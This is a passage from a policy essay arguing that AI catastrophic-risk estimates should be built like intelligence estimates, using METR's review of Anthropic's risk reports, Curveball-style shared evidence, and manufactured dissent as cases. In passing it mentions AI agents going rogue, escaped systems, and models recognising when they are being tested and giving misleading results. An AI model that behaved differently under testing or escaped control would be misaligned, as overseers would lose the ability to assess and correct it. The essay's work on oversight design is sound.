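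METR marked separately whether it agreed with each claim, whether the reasoning supported it and whether Anthropic had presented the information clearly. Intelligence estimates could do the same, since their dissents usually concern the conclusion. In 2002 the Energy Department sided with the majority on Iraq's nuclear programme but rejected the main argument for that view. A table like METR's would have shown this objection, which is lost when agencies are simply counted for or against the conclusion.

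The arrangement gave Anthropic considerable power over METR, which had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. It removed nothing from the review, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let developers only remove sensitive details.

Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents could go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The report is closer to an estimate because it covers several companies. But METR wrote it alone, so readers cannot see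 whether another evaluator would have disagreed.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Outside review has not become routine. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It had not requested one for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

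Without an official reviewer, readers had to rely on volunteers. One of them, thezvi, went through the August report claim by claim. He agreed that "low" was a sensible rating but rejected some of the reasons for it. For example, Anthropic argued that it would probably limit the harm from a widespread fault it had failed to detect. He replied that a company is unlikely to have protected itself against a fault it doesn't know about. His reply is a proper dissent because it disputes a specific assumption and gives a reason, but he had seen only the public text and Anthropic had no duty to answer him.

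These reports are also narrower than an estimate would be. Anthropic's August report covers the misalignment risks of its existing models, while a government deciding whether to build a shutdown system needs to know about every developer's models over the next ten years.

### Who could play the part of the agencies?

Government AI institutes are the most obvious candidates. Some, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, already test developers' models, and their staff can hold security clearances. But they belong to governments that may have promised voters an AI boom. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical skill and are free to disagree with ministers, but they see only what companies agree to show them. Academics can usually publish what they like, though few can examine unreleased models and some depend on companies for funding. Intelligence agencies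 would be needed to find out what foreign laboratories are hiding.

Developers know the most about their systems but also have the most to lose. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers model the paths from a dangerous system to harm and estimate how likely each one is, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits on acceptable risk set beforehand. Regulators should likewise compare an AI risk estimate with limits set beforehand. The people who judge how likely a catastrophe is should not also decide how much risk the public must accept, because they could then adjust their estimate to get the policy they want.

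Letting developers produce the first figure is riskier, since auditors tend to argue about the number they are given. Developers could instead formally vouch for the evidence they supply, as the collecting agencies have done since the Iraq failure. They could also correct errors in the draft and print a reply, but it would not count as a dissent. Anthropic itself writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that third parties should ideally determine whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

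The host matters at least as much as the participants, because it writes the main text and chairs the meetings.

| Host | Access | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Good on foreign secrets, poor on American companies | Weak while the Director also leads the president's AI force | Legal authority, but most of its work is secret |
| Government AI institute | Good on models that companies submit for testing | Depends on ministers for money and appointments | Answers to elected politicians |
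| Nonprofit evaluator | Whatever companies agree to show | Free of government, but needs companies' goodwill | Rests on its reputation |
| National academy or university | Mostly published research | Strong, if companies do not pay for the work | High among scientists, but nobody elected it |

The best host would probably be a small public body established by its own law, with a head whom the president could not easily dismiss and the right to demand documents from developers. It could publish the main estimate and keep foreign secrets in a classified annex that the intelligence agencies write. Scientists could start from the International AI Safety Report instead of summarising the literature again.

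Congress would have to create this body, which could take years, and companies would probably oppose giving it the power to demand documents. A nonprofit or a university could host a first attempt in the meantime. It would have less access to information, but it could at least test whether several bodies can agree on a question and record their disagreements clearly. A government that disliked the answer could ignore it more easily than an official estimate.

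### Bodies that share the same evidence

The separate bodies might be less independent than they look, because much of the evidence about a company's unreleased models comes from the company's own tests. If five bodies are all reassured by the same test results, an official who treats their judgments as five independent opinions repeats the mistake made over Curveball.

The host could reduce the problem by collecting each body's probabilities before the bodies meet, and by printing a list of the main evidence that shows who produced and who relied on each item. At least one body should run tests that the developer did not design. METR's agreement in May 2026 was stronger evidence because METR relied partly on its own measurements. The internal review in Anthropic's August report added less independent evidence because, according to thezvi, Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, wrote it.

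New tests do not guarantee independent evidence, however. If a model can recognise when someone is testing it, a second laboratory may get the same misleading result as the first. Many test designers also know each other and read the same papers. The list of evidence would show readers how much overlap there is but could not remove it.

### No outcomes to learn from

Nobody can score the specimen's second key judgment before 2036, and even then there will be only one result. The bodies could predict smaller events before then, such as whether the shutdown exercise will succeed or how many escapes developers will report next year. A body that keeps getting these wrong should lose influence, but even a perfect record would be little evidence that a body is right about what happens after a capable system escapes, which is the step in dispute.

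They should also write down their assumptions, so that a later reader can see which one failed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, and also recommends replacing exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, when there is little historical evidence. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows. But a band from 1 to 10 percent would include both the University Panel's 2 percent and another body's 9 percent, even though the two bodies would disagree about buying the $50 billion precaution.

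The lack of disasters so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has dangerous aims, or odds of 1 to 9. If a dangerous model would have a 50 percent chance of causing a visible incident in its first weeks, then several quiet weeks halve the odds to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent. But if it would wait for a better opportunity, the quiet weeks are not evidence either way, and the figure stays at 10 percent. METR was right to count its quiet weeks as evidence, but an estimate should state which kind of danger they help rule out.

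Indicators only work if nobody changes them when they are close to being met. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help people trying to build such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. It says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. That may be true, but readers can't tell whether the models would have crossed the old threshold. The host of an estimate should keep reporting against an indicator's original wording for several years after any change, though this would not help if the original indicator was poor.

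### Manufactured dissent

A company that fears regulation could pay a friendly institute to join the estimate and dissent. Making the experts look divided may be enough for the company's purposes, even if the institute doesn't win the argument. A campaign group could likewise pay for a dissent that favors regulation.

Combined figures make this easier. If the University Panel changed its estimate from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 9 percent to about 2 percent. If the Testing Institute changed its estimate from 30 percent to 90 percent, the plain average would rise from 14 percent to 34 percent. The median would stay at 10 percent in both cases, so a host that has to publish one number should probably use the median. But a company could still move the median by adding two friendly institutes.

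The host could allow a body to dissent only if it had examined the evidence and attended the meetings. The dissenting body would also have to publish its funding, its own probability estimate, the assumption it disputes and a result that would change its mind. The last requirement is the most useful, because someone paid to disagree will find it awkward to name such a result in advance.

These rules would let the host exclude critics it dislikes. A small university group that cannot afford to attend every meeting might have the best objection. Interested parties are also sometimes right, as the Air Force was about Soviet missiles in the late 1960s. Admitting a doubtful dissent and printing who paid for it would therefore be safer than rejecting it, even though some readers will not look at the funding.

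### Summaries that leave the dissents out

Summaries of an AI estimate would probably drop caveats and dissents, as some summaries of intelligence assessments on Iraq's weapons and Covid-19 did. Someone could summarise METR's May 2026 review as "outside experts agree that the risk is very low", which is accurate but omits that those experts found the evidence inadequate.

The host can make this harder by writing the short version itself and putting the disagreement in the first sentence. For the specimen, that sentence might read: "Three bodies put the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 2, 10 and 30 percent, because they disagree about whether people could shut down an escaped AI system in time." A journalist can quote that as easily as a sentence with a single figure. The participants could also agree at the start that if anyone publishes the main judgment without the dissents, the dissenting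 bodies may publish their dissents themselves.

Old versions should stay public too. After Anthropic planned to correct its account of the employee survey, METR wrote an updated review that left out its objection to that account. METR published both versions and advised readers to use the original. If it had published only the update, readers would not have known that a reviewer had needed to ask for the correction.

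No rule can stop a minister or a newspaper from quoting only the figure they like. A body whose dissent depends on classified evidence may also be unable to publish that dissent, and would then have to rely on members of Congress who had read the full text.
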